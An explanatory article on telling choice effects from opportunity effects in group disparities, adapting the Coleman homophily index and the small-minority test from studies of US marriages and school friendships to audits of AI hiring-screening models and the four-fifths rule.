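# Choice or opportunity: using the small-minority test to read group disparities in AI decisions

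## Why a group disparity can come from the choice or from the pool

A group disparity is a gap between the rates at which a decision process selects members of different groups. Suppose a screening model, a program that scores job applications for a recruiter, shortlists 20 people, 2 of them women. That count alone doesn't show whether the model disfavours women. If women made up 10% of the applicant pool, the model shortlisted them at the same rate as men. If they made up half, it shortlisted them at a much lower rate than men, and if they made up only 4%, at a higher rate.

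A lopsided shortlist can therefore have two sources. The *choice effect* is the part of a disparity that comes from how the chooser weighs group membership among the options it has. The *opportunity effect* is the part that comes from which options the chooser had. An employer who finds a choice effect has a reason to retrain or replace the model. If the whole disparity is an opportunity effect, a new model will probably produce much the same shortlist, so the employer should look instead at where the job advert ran, or at any filter that removed applications before the model compared them.

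Because of such filters, counting the applications on file may also not show whether a disparity came from the choice or from the pool. The candidates an auditor has on file (the *recorded pool*) can differ from the candidates the model compared (the *effective pool*). Sociologists faced a very similar problem decades ago when they tried to explain why friends and spouses resemble each other. They could see the friendships and marriages, but usually not the people each person had the chance to befriend or marry.

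### Group size limits contact

The resemblance between people and their contacts is well documented. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) review the research in *Birds of a Feather* and define *homophily* as the principle that similar people have contact at a higher rate than dissimilar people. They find it in marriage, friendship, work relations and even who appears in public with whom. In the United States, they find the deepest divide by race and ethnicity.

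Friendship patterns can reflect the sizes of the groups as well as people's preference for their own kind, as Peter Blau pointed out in his 1977 book *Inequality and Heterogeneity*. Part of the argument is counting. Every friendship across a group line involves one person from each side, so the smaller group must have more such friendships per person, as Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007) point out in *An Economic Model of Friendship*. In a school with 10 minority students, 90 majority students and 90 friendships between the groups, the average minority student has nine friends in the other group and the average majority student has one, whatever their preferences.

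Marriage figures show the same asymmetry. *Theories of Ego Network Homogeneity*, a chapter in Lizardo and Jilbert's online textbook *Social Networks*, gives 2013 US intermarriage rates of 58% for American Indians and 7% for White people. American Indians have far fewer potential partners within their own group than White people do, so the difference in rates doesn't show that they are eight times as open to marrying out.

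The set of people someone might realistically marry depends on more than how many of each group live nearby. McPherson and colleagues describe a case in which Blau's prediction at first failed because population shares did not explain marriages between Black and White Americans well. In areas where Black Americans made up more of the population, the gaps between the two groups in education and income were also larger. Once researchers controlled for those gaps, group size did predict the pattern. The set of people an employer might realistically hire presumably also depends on more than the size of each group.

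### Sorting beyond the baseline

Blau's point suggests a first correction, subtracting what group sizes alone would produce. McPherson and colleagues call this part *baseline homophily*. If a minority makes up 10% of a population and people form ties at random, 10% of a minority member's ties will be to other minority members. They call anything above that figure *inbreeding homophily*, though the term does not refer to kinship here.

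McPherson and colleagues warn against reading the excess as preference. Inbreeding homophily, as they use the term, includes the effect of personal preference, but it also includes sorting by workplaces, clubs and other settings smaller than the whole population, and sorting on some other trait that correlates with group membership.

In 1987 work on voluntary organisations, McPherson and Smith-Lovin drew a distinction closer to what an auditor wants, between *choice homophily* and *induced homophily*. Kossinets and Watts define both formally in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (2009). Induced homophily is the level that random mixing within each setting would produce, given who is in which setting. Choice homophily is any excess over that level. In Kossinets and Watts's example, schoolteachers are mostly women and investment bankers mostly men, so contacts at work will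 tend to be between people of the same gender even if nobody in either profession considers gender when choosing among colleagues.

Suppose a school employs 80 women and 20 men, and a bank employs 20 women and 80 men. Women are half of the 200 people, so the baseline for a woman's contacts is 50% women. If everyone mixes at random, but only with colleagues, the contacts of the 80 women at the school are 80% women and those of the 20 women at the bank are 20% women. The average across all 100 women is 68%. The 18 points between 50% and 68% count as inbreeding homophily, even though nobody's choice of colleague produced them. If a survey found that women's contacts were 75% women, only the 7 points above 68% would be choice homophily.

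An analyst who knew only the overall population would have attributed all 25 points to preference. An audit of a screening model risks the same error, because the population figure is easy to get but the make-up of each setting often is not. Without that information, an auditor can mistake the effect of the pool for bias in the model.

Earlier choices can shape the pool itself, and no subtraction removes this complication. People choose their settings, sometimes because of who else will be there. Kossinets and Watts mention academics who ask who else is coming before they accept a conference invitation. Those earlier choices had constraints of their own, which may reflect still earlier choices, and so on. Kossinets and Watts followed 30,396 people at a large American university through a year of e-mail records, and concluded that preference and structure each played a part and reinforced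 each other. Over many rounds, even a modest preference for similar people could produce strikingly segregated networks. Similarly, an employer's past hiring decisions may influence who applies now, in which case part of this year's opportunity effect began as a choice effect. Splitting a disparity into choice and opportunity shows where it arises in one round of selection, but not who is to blame for the state of the pool.

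### The Coleman index

To compare settings, researchers need to measure how far selection departs from the baseline. Let *p*, the minority share, be the fraction of the population or pool that belongs to the minority. Let *q*, the selected share, be the minority's fraction of the ties formed or people selected. For friendships, *q* covers only the ties of minority members, so it is the share of their friends who are also in the minority. A screening model belongs to no group, so for a shortlist *q* is the minority's share of the names.

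The sociologist James Coleman proposed the standard measure in 1958, and Franz, Marsili and Pin (2008), in *Observed choices and underlying opportunities*, write it as

H = (q − p) / (1 − p)

The numerator is the excess over the baseline, and the denominator is the largest excess possible, since *q* cannot go above 1. H is therefore 0 when selection mirrors the population and 1 when only the minority is chosen. If a minority makes up 10% of a town and 28% of minority members' friends are also from the minority, H is 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2. The formula can be rearranged as q = H + (1 − H)p, which gives the result you would expect if minority members reserved a fifth of their friendships for their own group and formed the rest at random.

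Reporting only the gap, q − p, can mislead because the largest possible gap depends on the size of the group. A group that makes up 95% of a population and has no outside friends shows a gap of 5 percentage points. So does a group that makes up half of a population and has 55% of its friendships inside the group. H is 1 for the first group, which is completely closed, and 0.1 for the second, which is nearly indifferent.

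The correction matters in real data too. Currarini and colleagues describe an American high school in which White students were 51% of the student body and Black students 38%. In both groups, 85% of friendships were with students of the same race. That exceeds the groups' shares of the student body by 34 and 47 points, which makes Black students look much more inward-looking. Their scores on the Coleman index are much closer, at 0.69 for White students and 0.76 for Black students.

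In audits, the usual worry is that a model selects too few of a minority, which makes H negative. The lowest value H can take depends on *p*, so a plot of H against *p* can make a severe exclusion look mild merely because the excluded group is small. A model that picks no women from a pool that is half women has an H of −1, but if women are 10% of the pool, the same total exclusion gives only −0.11. *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2009) mentions in a footnote an alternative for this direction, which divides the gap by −p instead of 1 − p. That version is 0 at the baseline and 1 under total exclusion, whatever the size of the group.

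H is also an imperfect measure of preference, even when it is positive. In *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) built artificial networks with a fixed strength of preference and checked whether the usual measures recovered it. Even when the preference stayed the same, the results changed with the relative sizes of the groups and the number of ties each group formed. They report that Coleman's index has this weakness, as do simpler measures. Dividing by 1 − *p* therefore fixes the scale of the index but leaves it dependent on *p*.

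### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Employment regulators instead start with the *selection rate*, the number of people selected from a group divided by the number from that group in the pool. If 50 women apply and 2 make the shortlist, the selection rate for women is 4%. The *selection-rate ratio* is the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's, and it is 1 when both groups are selected at the same rate.

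American practice uses a similar measure, the *impact ratio*, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest selection rate, so it never exceeds 1. New York City's audit law for automated hiring tools also uses this term. With two groups, the minority's impact ratio equals the selection-rate ratio as long as the minority's selection rate is no higher than the majority's.

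The best-known threshold is the *four-fifths rule*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and the 2024 edition keeps the same threshold. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in August 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), is now trying to withdraw from the guidelines. It sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. It adds that, according to the EEOC, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The arithmetic behind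 the rule will remain useful even if the rule is withdrawn.

That arithmetic turns out to need only *p* and *q*. Let the pool hold N people and the shortlist S. The minority has pN people in the pool and qS on the shortlist, so its selection rate is qS / pN. The majority's is (1 − q)S / (1 − p)N. When one rate is divided by the other, S and N cancel:

selection-rate ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

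The ratio is the odds that a shortlisted person belongs to the minority, divided by the odds that a person in the pool does. With 50 women among 200 applicants and 2 women among 20 on the shortlist, the selection rates are 4% for women and 12% for men, a ratio of one third. The formula gives (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.25 / 0.75), which is also one third. An auditor who can compute an impact ratio for two groups can therefore compute a Coleman index from the same records, and a sociologist who has *p* and *q* can apply the four-fifths rule.

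Here is the opening example again, with the same shortlist of 2 women and 18 men drawn from four different pools of 200 applicants.

| Women in the pool | p | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Selection-rate ratio | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 25% | 9.4% | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 4% | 12% | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2% | 18% | 0.11 | −0.80 |

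In the first row the men fall below four-fifths, because their selection rate is 0.375 of the women's. The women fall below it between the second row and the third. The ratio of their selection rate to the men's is 0.81 with 24 women in the pool and 0.78 with 25, so a single application can change whether this shortlist passes.

The two measures always agree on the direction of a disparity, but the same ratio can correspond to different values of H. A ratio of one third corresponds to an H of −0.20 when women are a quarter of the pool and −0.50 when they are half of it. The ratio compares individual candidates' chances, while H also reflects how many minority candidates there were.

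Neither measure can correct for an auditor using the wrong pool. In the third row, 50 women and 150 men are on file. Suppose a location filter ran before the model and left 10 women and 90 men. The model then shortlisted 2 of the women and 18 of the men, an even 20% of each group. An auditor working from the applications on file would still compute a ratio of one third, the same ratio that a model strongly tilted against women would have produced from the full pool.

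Franz and colleagues designed their method for cases like this, where the analyst sees the outcomes but not the actual options. Their small-minority test compares many settings with different minority shares and measures how much sorting remains where the minority is very small. They tried it on marriages in American states and friendships in American schools, and did not discuss software. A screening model differs from a student or a spouse in several ways, most plainly in that the candidates do not also choose the model. An auditor would want to isolate the model's *learned preference*, meaning a change in its choice that the group signal causes when the rest of the record and the pool are held fixed. Can a method built for friendships and marriages distinguish that preference from the effect of the pool?

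## The small-minority test and how it works

Members of a very small minority rarely meet each other by chance. If schools assign students to classes of 30 at random and a minority makes up 1% of the students, about three-quarters of its members will have no classmate from their own group. Even if the remaining quarter befriended only each other, only about 25% of the minority's friendships in class could be within the group. If the minority makes up 0.1%, that maximum falls to about 3%. The students may strongly prefer friends from their own group, but few will have a classmate from that group to befriend.

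Suppose a survey found that a third of the minority's friendships stayed inside the group even in the 0.1% schools. Preference could not produce that figure if students were assigned to classes at random, so something must be bringing these students together. Perhaps the schools put them in the same class.

Franz and colleagues based the small-minority test on this reasoning. The analyst plots the Coleman index H against *p*, with one point for each setting, and examines the trend as *p* approaches zero. If own-group sorting persists in that limit, opportunities are biased, but if it disappears, choice can explain the sorting.

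The direction is easy to reverse, because sorting that survives in the tiniest minority looks like the mark of a stubborn preference. Pin, Franz and Marsili (2008), in *Opportunity and choice in social networks*, another version of the same paper, even make a slip on this point. They attribute an excess of "inter-type" links in very small minorities to opportunity, where their argument requires an excess of same-type links. (The journal Science and Culture (2010) published the paper in an issue on econophysics, the use of methods from physics on economic and social data.)

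### From surroundings to ties

In the model behind the test, each person has *K* possible contacts and forms ties with a smaller number, *k*, of them. For a school, Pin and colleagues suggest about 30 possible contacts, the size of a typical class, and about 6 friends. For marriage, all the possible contacts are of the opposite sex.

The first assumption concerns who is in a minority member's surroundings. Write p̄ for the minority's share of them:

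p̄ = π + (1 − π)p

Here π is the *clustering share*, the minority share that remains in a minority member's surroundings when the minority has almost disappeared from the population. With π = 0.03, it is as if 3% of a minority member's contacts always came from their own group and the other 97% came from the population at random. With π = 0, the surroundings have the same minority share as the population, and opportunities are unbiased. Coleman's formula rearranges to the same form, so π is the Coleman index of the surroundings. Pin and colleagues chose a straight line for simplicity and did not derive it from how people come to live or study together.

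The second assumption concerns choice. When minority members form ties, they give each own-group contact a weight of 1 + *x* and each other contact a weight of 1. The *group weight*, w = 1 + x, is how many times likelier someone is to pick an own-group option than an otherwise equal one. So *x* = 0 is neutral, and *x* = 4 makes an own-group contact five times as likely a pick. As long as people have many more contacts than ties, so that they don't run out of own-group options, the minority's share of its own members' ties is

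q = w p̄ / (w p̄ + 1 − p̄)

The same relation is simpler in odds:

q / (1 − q) = w × p̄ / (1 − p̄)

Preference multiplies the odds set by the surroundings. Dividing both sides by the odds on the right gives the selection-rate ratio from the previous section, with p̄ in place of *p*. An analyst who could observe the surroundings could calculate *w* from p̄ and *q* alone, so the test is meant for cases where p̄ is unknown.

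What remains is to put *q* into the Coleman index. The algebra is shortest for 1 − H, which equals (1 − q)/(1 − p). Since 1 − p̄ = (1 − π)(1 − p), the factor 1 − p cancels:

1 − H = (1 − π) / (1 + x p̄)

Setting *p* to zero gives the intercept A, and differentiating there gives the slope B. For small minorities, then,

H(p) ≈ A + Bp

A = π(1 + x) / (1 + πx)

B = x[(1 − π) / (1 + πx)]²

If π is zero, A is zero however large *x* is, as in the classroom argument, and the slope is *x*. If *x* is zero and π is positive, H equals π at every minority share, so the plot is a flat line above zero. If both are zero, H is zero throughout. A plot that goes to zero is therefore compatible with choice but doesn't establish it, since a population with no sorting would also produce one, and only a positive slope points to preference.

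The small-minority test depends on Coleman's index changing with group size while preference stays fixed, a property that Sajjadi and colleagues count as a defect. If H did not vary with *p* at a fixed preference, comparing settings with different minority shares would give no information about where the sorting came from.

### Working back from the line

A and B each mix the two effects, so neither is a direct reading of opportunity or of choice. But there are two of them and two unknowns, and the equations can be inverted. From the expression for 1 − H at *p* = 0, 1 − A = (1 − π)/(1 + πx), so B is just x(1 − A)². Hence

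x = B / (1 − A)²

π = A(1 − A) / (1 − A + B)

For marriages of Black Americans in 2000, for example, Franz and colleagues fitted a line across states with A = 0.322 and B = 6.762. Then 1 − A is 0.678 and its square is 0.460, so *x* is 6.762 / 0.460, or about 14.7. The clustering share is 0.322 × 0.678 / (0.678 + 6.762), or about 0.029. On these estimates, a Black person was about 16 times as likely to choose a Black potential spouse as an otherwise equal one from outside the group, and their surroundings would be about 3% Black even in a state with almost no Black residents.

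The intercept is eleven times the clustering share because strong preference amplifies a small amount of clustering. In surroundings that are 2.9% Black, the odds of drawing a Black partner are about 3 to 100. A group weight of 15.7 raises those odds to about 47 to 100, a share of 32%. The table shows the same inflation for a fixed clustering share of 3%.

| Group weight (w) | Intercept (A) if π = 0 | Intercept (A) if π = 0.03 |
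|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 15.7 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.48 |

So A can serve as a test for an opportunity effect, because in the model A is zero exactly when π is zero. A doesn't measure the effect's size, and ranking groups by their intercepts may put them in the wrong order.

The estimates are also fairly rough. For the same marriages, Pin and colleagues report A = 0.38 and B = 5.3, which give *x* = 13.7 and π = 0.040. The group weight is nearly the same in both versions of the paper, but the clustering share is more than a third higher.

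### Marriages in American states

The marriage data come from 5% samples of the 1980, 1990 and 2000 US censuses. Each state in each census gives one data point per minority. For racial minorities, Pin and colleagues kept only the states where the group made up less than 10% of the population, which left 30 points per census for Black Americans and about 50 for the others. They also treated people with at least four years of college as a minority, using every state for that group. The ranges below are their 95% confidence intervals.

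| Minority and census | A | B | x | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 1980 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 29.4 ± 13.4 | 0.057 ± 0.02 |
| Black, 1990 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 20.1 ± 5.4 | 0.046 ± 0.01 |
| Black, 2000 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 13.7 ± 4.3 | 0.040 ± 0.01 |
| Asian, 1980 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 8.3 ± 4.0 | 21.9 ± 11.3 | 0.026 ± 0.01 |
| Asian, 2000 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 5.5 ± 2.2 | 19.1 ± 8.7 | 0.042 ± 0.02 |
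| Native American, 1980 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 6.8 ± 1.6 | 9.6 ± 2.5 | 0.018 ± 0.01 |
| Native American, 2000 | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 4.1 ± 1.3 | 5.9 ± 2.0 | 0.029 ± 0.01 |
| Hispanic, 1980 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 6.5 ± 2.7 | 18.4 ± 8.4 | 0.034 ± 0.01 |
| College-educated, 1980 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.7 | 0.113 ± 0.04 |
| College-educated, 2000 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 0.081 ± 0.02 |

Every intercept is clearly above zero, so by the test's logic all of these groups had biased opportunities. This is unsurprising when the setting is a whole state, because people marry within towns, workplaces and circles of friends, where a group's share can differ a lot from its statewide share.

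Vermont illustrates what the 1980 intercept for Black Americans means. Jego and Roehner (2007), in *A physicist's view of the notion of "racism"*, used the same series of census samples and list the state as 0.49% Black in 1980. They found about as many mixed couples with a Black partner as couples in which both partners were Black. Because each mixed couple includes one Black person and each Black couple includes two, about two-thirds of the Black people in couples had a Black partner. Under random pairing, only about 0.5% would have. The Coleman index is therefore roughly 0.67, close to the fitted intercept of 0.65, though a 5% sample of Vermont can't have contained many such couples.

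The comparison between race and education depends on the inversion. In 1980, the clustering share was 0.057 for Black Americans and 0.113 for college graduates, which implies that graduates' opportunities were more biased. The intercepts alone would suggest the opposite, at 0.65 for Black Americans and 0.22 for graduates. Pin and colleagues conclude that the opportunity effect is stronger for the college-educated than for any racial minority, while the choice effect is much weaker. This seems plausible, since colleges and professional workplaces put graduates in each other's company for years. In 2000, graduates were only 2.7 times as likely to pick a fellow graduate as an otherwise equal non-graduate.

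The slopes require the same care, because B equals x(1 − A)², so a high intercept A holds the slope down. For Black Americans, B rose from 3.7 in 1980 to 5.3 in 2000 because the intercept dropped sharply. The estimate of *x* fell by more than half, from 29.4 to 13.7, so the rise in B does not show that preference for partners of the same race had grown.

Pin and colleagues report a clear decrease in both effects for Black Americans. The intercept clearly fell, but most of that fall could reflect weaker preference. If *x* had changed but π had stayed at its 1980 level, A would still have fallen from 0.65 to 0.47, about two-thirds of the way to 0.38. The fall in π, from 0.057 to 0.040, is within the margin of error. For graduates, both effects stayed nearly constant, and the points from all three censuses lay close to one line, even though the share of graduates rose by 46%.

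Jego and Roehner also found that intermarriage was more common where a minority was small, but they read the state figures differently. They concluded that the same population can be tolerant towards a small minority and segregative towards a large one. Their results for White people born in California and living in other states serve as a control. This group married people born elsewhere at a rate close to random in most states, with no significant slope, so comparing states does not by itself create a pattern.

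However, the pattern for race doesn't require attitudes to vary. With π = 0 and *x* = 13.7 in the model, H is 0.06 where the minority is 0.5% of the population and 0.58 where it is 10%, even though the preference is the same in both places. The larger group offers its members more of the partners they already prefer. But the test can't rule out Jego and Roehner's explanation. If people do become less open as a minority grows, the slope will include that change, and the formula will overstate *x*.

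### Friendships in American schools

For friendships, Pin and colleagues used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health). *In-School*, Add Health's description of its school survey, reports that more than 90,000 students in grades 7 to 12 filled in a questionnaire between September 1994 and April 1995 and identified their friends from a school roster. Each minority below the 10% limit in a school is one data point. Pin and colleagues counted two students as friends if at least one named the other. They report similar results when counting only mutual nominations, though with more missing data.

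For school friendships, the intercepts are almost exactly zero, at 0.01 for both Black and Asian students and −0.02 for Hispanic students. The slopes for Black, Asian and Hispanic students are 5.6 ± 1.0, 3.3 ± 1.3 and 0.9 ± 0.7. Sorting nearly disappears as the minority shrinks, so the test shows no opportunity effect, and preference can explain the sorting that remains. The estimates of *x*, in the same order, are 5.7, 3.4 and 0.8, well below those for the same groups' marriages.

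An intercept near zero rules out clustering only to within its margin of error. For Asian and Hispanic students that margin is ± 0.04, and even the upper end corresponds to a clustering share of only about 1%. The table prints ± 0.39 for Black students, which can't be right. In an ordinary straight-line fit where no minority share exceeds 0.10, the margin on the intercept can be at most a tenth of the margin on the slope, so at most ± 0.10 here. A margin of ± 0.39 would make the result almost worthless, since an intercept of 0.40 would also fit. The likely value is ± 0.039, in line with the other two groups.

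Pin and colleagues had expected opportunities in schools to be unbiased, reasoning that class formation should not depend on race. They considered one exception, academic tracking, which groups students by grades and would separate them by race if grades differed by race. They judged any such bias negligible, citing earlier research and the Add Health data. Using the same survey, Currarini and colleagues, including Pin, nevertheless estimated strong meeting biases for Black and Asian students.

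The school and marriage results both measure opportunity relative to a boundary the analyst chose. In the school data, *p* is the minority's share of the school, so whatever sent Black and White children to different schools is already part of *p* and can't appear in π. In the marriage data, *p* is the minority's share of the state, so π includes the effect of every kind of separation within the state, including separate schools. The finding that marriages show an opportunity effect and friendships do not therefore partly reflects the difference in size between states and schools.

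### Race and education together

People differ in race and education at once, and the estimates so far treat one attribute at a time. Pin and colleagues therefore asked whether the two sort people independently. They took Black college graduates as the minority, and extended the formula for surroundings to two attributes, *a* and *b*:

p̄ₐᵦ = πₐπᵦ + πₐ(1 − πᵦ)p(b|a) + (1 − πₐ)πᵦp(a|b) + (1 − πₐ)(1 − πᵦ)pₐᵦ

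The first term, πₐπᵦ, is the probability that a contact shares both attributes because of clustering on both. The second term covers contacts who share race through clustering and happen to be graduates, at the rate p(b|a) found among Black people generally. The third reverses the roles of race and graduate status, and the last covers contacts drawn at random from the population. Pin and colleagues then combined the two preferences into one weight, fitted πₐ and πᵦ to the marriages of Black graduates, and compared the results with the values from the separate analyses. The new values fell outside the original 95% intervals, so the researchers rejected independence.

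That rejection is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula for the combined preference has a flaw. It gives

1 + xₐᵦ = (1 + xₐ)(1 + xᵦ) / [1 + (1 + xₐ) + (1 + xᵦ)]

With no preference on either attribute, both *x* values are zero and the right-hand side is 1/3. The formula therefore implies that a person indifferent to race and education would be one-third as likely to pick a Black graduate as an otherwise equal person of another type. This is because the denominator adds up the weights of the three other types, when it should average them in proportion to how common each type is. With the 2000 estimates, 13.7 for race and 1.7 for education, the formula gives Black graduates a combined weight of about 2.2, compared with 14.7 for race alone. Understating the preference raises the amount of clustering in the fit, which might have pushed the π values outside their intervals even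 if race and education were independent.

There is better evidence that correlated attributes can distort estimates of this kind. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) works out how a preference on one attribute creates sorting on another. In one of its simulated schools, 92% of Black students and 16% of White students are women. The students strongly prefer friends of their own gender and have no racial preference. Yet only 23% of friendships cross racial lines, against 49% expected by chance. An analyst with data only on race would compute a Coleman index of about 0.53 and might well report a racial preference.

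They then studied friendships in 139 European school classes, using migration background and sex as the two attributes. In every class, a model with both described the friendships better than a model with background alone. In the 69 classes where their model fitted well enough for further analysis, leaving out sex inflated the estimated preference about background, and the inflation grew with the correlation between sex and background. Eminente and colleagues compute the index over all ties in a class, not only the minority's, so their formulas don't apply directly to the small-minority test, but the test has the same underlying problem. If Black and White Americans differ in education and people prefer spouses with similar schooling, part of the *x* for race in the marriage data is a preference about education.

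### What the estimates assume

The method fits one line to thirty states, giving a minority a single *x* and a single π in a given year. This makes sense only if the states were alike in everything but *p*, so that Vermont and Massachusetts, for example, differed only in how many Black people lived there. That assumption is doubtful for the larger minority shares, because the gaps between Black and White Americans in education and income were wider in areas with more Black residents. Individual states and schools also scatter widely around the fitted lines. For Asian Americans in 1980, the interval for *x* runs from 10.6 to 33.2.

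The straight line is an approximation, and it is a poor one when preference is strong. By the exact formula, H rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a line fitted to points between 0 and 10% tends to have too high an intercept. Pin and colleagues noticed the problem when they fitted lines to artificial data generated from their model. The intercepts and slopes nearly always fell within the original confidence intervals, but they had a systematic error, which the researchers attributed to this curvature. In some cases, a curve that rose with roughly the square root of *p* fitted the real data better. They kept the straight line because they had no theoretical reason to use the square root, and they report that the qualitative conclusions were the same.

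To calculate the size of the error from the model, suppose there is no clustering, *x* is 13.7, and the settings are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The true intercept is zero, but the best-fitting straight line has an intercept of about 0.10, so an analyst would report an opportunity effect that does not exist. The intercepts for Black Americans are much too large for this error to explain. Those for Native Americans, between 0.14 and 0.17, are less secure, because the same calculation gives a false intercept of 0.03 to 0.06 for preferences as strong as theirs.

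The 10% cut-off limits the curvature, and Pin and colleagues say that moving it did not change the results qualitatively. They applied no cut-off to education, and no American state has a share of graduates near zero. The intercepts for graduates therefore come from extending the line well beyond the data. Even without clustering, a preference of *x* = 1.7 at graduate shares around 20% would give a line with an intercept of about 0.06, a third of the 0.19 they found for 2000.

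*x* reflects the majority's choices as well as the minority's. A marriage or friendship needs both sides to agree, so if the majority turned down minority members who wanted to marry out, *x* would be as high as if the minority kept to itself. Pin and colleagues therefore describe the choice effect as a property of the population's collective choices, which can't be traced to individuals. They call their distinction between choice and external constraints "theoretical at best", and suggest using it mainly to look for institutions that keep groups apart.

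## When the test gives the wrong answer about people

Franz and colleagues rely on four premises to draw conclusions about opportunities from a plotted line. Sorting must rise with *p* in roughly a straight line. Biased opportunities must leave some sorting even in the smallest minorities. People's choices must not shape their own surroundings, and a preference of a given strength must look the same in every setting. All four premises can fail for people, though some failures change only the size of the estimates while others reverse the conclusion.

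### A curve that looks like an intercept

With no opportunity effect, the clustering share π is zero and the exact formula for the Coleman index reduces to

H = xp / (1 + xp)

With *x* = 14.7, the estimate for marriages of Black Americans in 2000, H is 0.13 in a setting with a minority share of 1%, 0.42 at 5% and 0.60 at 10%. The best-fitting straight line through ten such settings, with shares of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, has a slope of 4.99 and an intercept of 0.139, although the true intercept is zero.

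The false intercept is larger here than the 0.10 found earlier for settings spread evenly from 0 to 10%, mainly because no setting here has a minority below 1%, where the curve is steepest. Adding a few settings below 1% would therefore help more than adding many at around 5%.

The same error distorts the other estimates. Applying the inversion to the fitted line gives *x* = 6.7 and π = 0.021, when the true values are 14.7 and zero. The analyst would understate the preference by more than half and estimate a clustering share not far below the 0.029 that Franz and colleagues report for the real marriages.

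Franz and colleagues address this problem by repeating all their measurements with a non-linear fit based on the model itself, and their qualitative conclusions did not change. This is the right check because a fit that follows the model's own curve should not produce a false intercept. The result supports the finding that marriages show some opportunity effect. It gives less support to the sizes of *x* and π, since the published values still come from the straight-line fits. Franz and colleagues say that better estimates would require more sophisticated methods.

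Within the model, a change of scale would be enough. The exact formula can be rearranged as

H / (1 − H) = A / (1 − A) + xp

Under the model, plotting H / (1 − H) against *p* gives a straight line at every minority share. The slope is *x*, and the line passes through zero if there is no opportunity effect. The ten points above would fall exactly on such a line, with a slope of 14.7. Franz and colleagues don't use this plot. With real data, the ratio grows without limit as H approaches 1, so a few small groups whose members marry only each other could dominate the fit.

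Curvature of this kind can only raise the intercept. It can falsely suggest an effect of opportunities but can't hide a real one, so it doesn't explain why the school friendships had intercepts near zero. If anything, those intercepts are slightly lower than curvature would predict. A preference of *x* = 5.7, the estimate for Black students, would give a false intercept of about 0.04 over the same ten settings. The intercept in the data was 0.01, and the difference is probably within the margin of error.

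### Biased meetings that fade as the group shrinks

The intercepts for school friendships are near zero, but *Identifying the roles of race-based choice and chance in high school friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2010) estimates from the same survey that Asian and Black students met students of their own race at rates far above that race's share of the school.

In their model, students arrive at something like a party, meet other students, and leave when one more friend is no longer worth the time. A student with *s* friends of the same race and *d* friends of other races gets a benefit of (s + γd)^α. The parameter γ is the value of a friend of another race relative to one of the student's own, so γ = 1 means indifference. The parameter α is below 1, which makes each additional friend worth less than the last. If *q* is the share of the people they meet who are of their own race, students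 stay until their number of friends is proportional to

[γ + (1 − γ)q]^(α / (1 − α))

When γ is 1, the number of friends students make doesn't depend on *q*. When γ is low, students who mostly meet their own race find the party more rewarding, so they stay longer and make more friends. Currarini and colleagues therefore infer preference from how the number of friends students have changes with the people they meet. They estimate α at 0.55. For Black students, γ is 0.55, so a student who met only Black students would make about 2.1 times as many friends as one who met none. For Asian students, γ is 0.90 and the factor is only 1.14.

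The evidence for these preferences is weaker than it looks from the figures. On average, the number of friends rises from about 5.5 in the smallest groups to 7.8 in a group that makes up its whole school. Among Hispanic students, the number falls as the group grows. In the supporting information, Currarini and colleagues trace this to one school, where Hispanic students were 89% of the student body and averaged fewer than five friends. In a 2009 draft, they had found more preference bias among White and Asian students than among Black and Hispanic students, but in the published version Asian students have the least and Black students the most.

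The second half of the model covers meetings. If a group makes up a share *m* of the people at the party, its members meet each other at the rate

q = m^(1/β)

When β = 1, students meet members of each group in proportion to that group's share of those present. Currarini and colleagues estimate a β of 7 for Asian students, 7.5 for Black students, 2.5 for Hispanic students and 1 for White students. If Asian students are half of those present and β is 7, about 91% of the people they meet are Asian.

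As *m* goes to zero, so does m^(1/β), whatever the value of β. H will therefore be zero in the limit even if meetings are biased at every group size that occurs in a real school. Franz and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because their formula for a minority member's surroundings leaves a fixed remainder, π, however small the group becomes. That assumption suits a minority concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, but not a bias that depends on the group having enough members. Clubs can cause such a bias, and a school with only two Korean students is unlikely to have a Korean club.

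The meeting formula might also explain why H sometimes rose with roughly the square root of *p* in the original data. If students accept everyone they meet and β is 2, then *q* equals the square root of *p*, and H is close to *q* for small minorities. Biased meetings could therefore produce a square-root curve without any preference. This is only a possibility, because neither paper makes the connection and the power function is just a convenient choice.

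A β of 7, however, does not fit small groups. If Asian students are 5% of those present, the formula gives 0.05^(1/7), so about 65% of the people they meet, and therefore of their friends, should be Asian. That makes H about 0.63. The curve that Currarini and colleagues fitted to all groups gives an H of 0.13 at a 5% share, which corresponds to 18% of friendships. Their regression for separate races gives Asian students an H of 0.16 in schools with fewer than 1,000 students and 0.23 in larger ones. The straight line that Franz and colleagues fitted for Asian students gives 0.18. The two papers' estimates of sorting are similar, and all are far below what a β of 7 implies.

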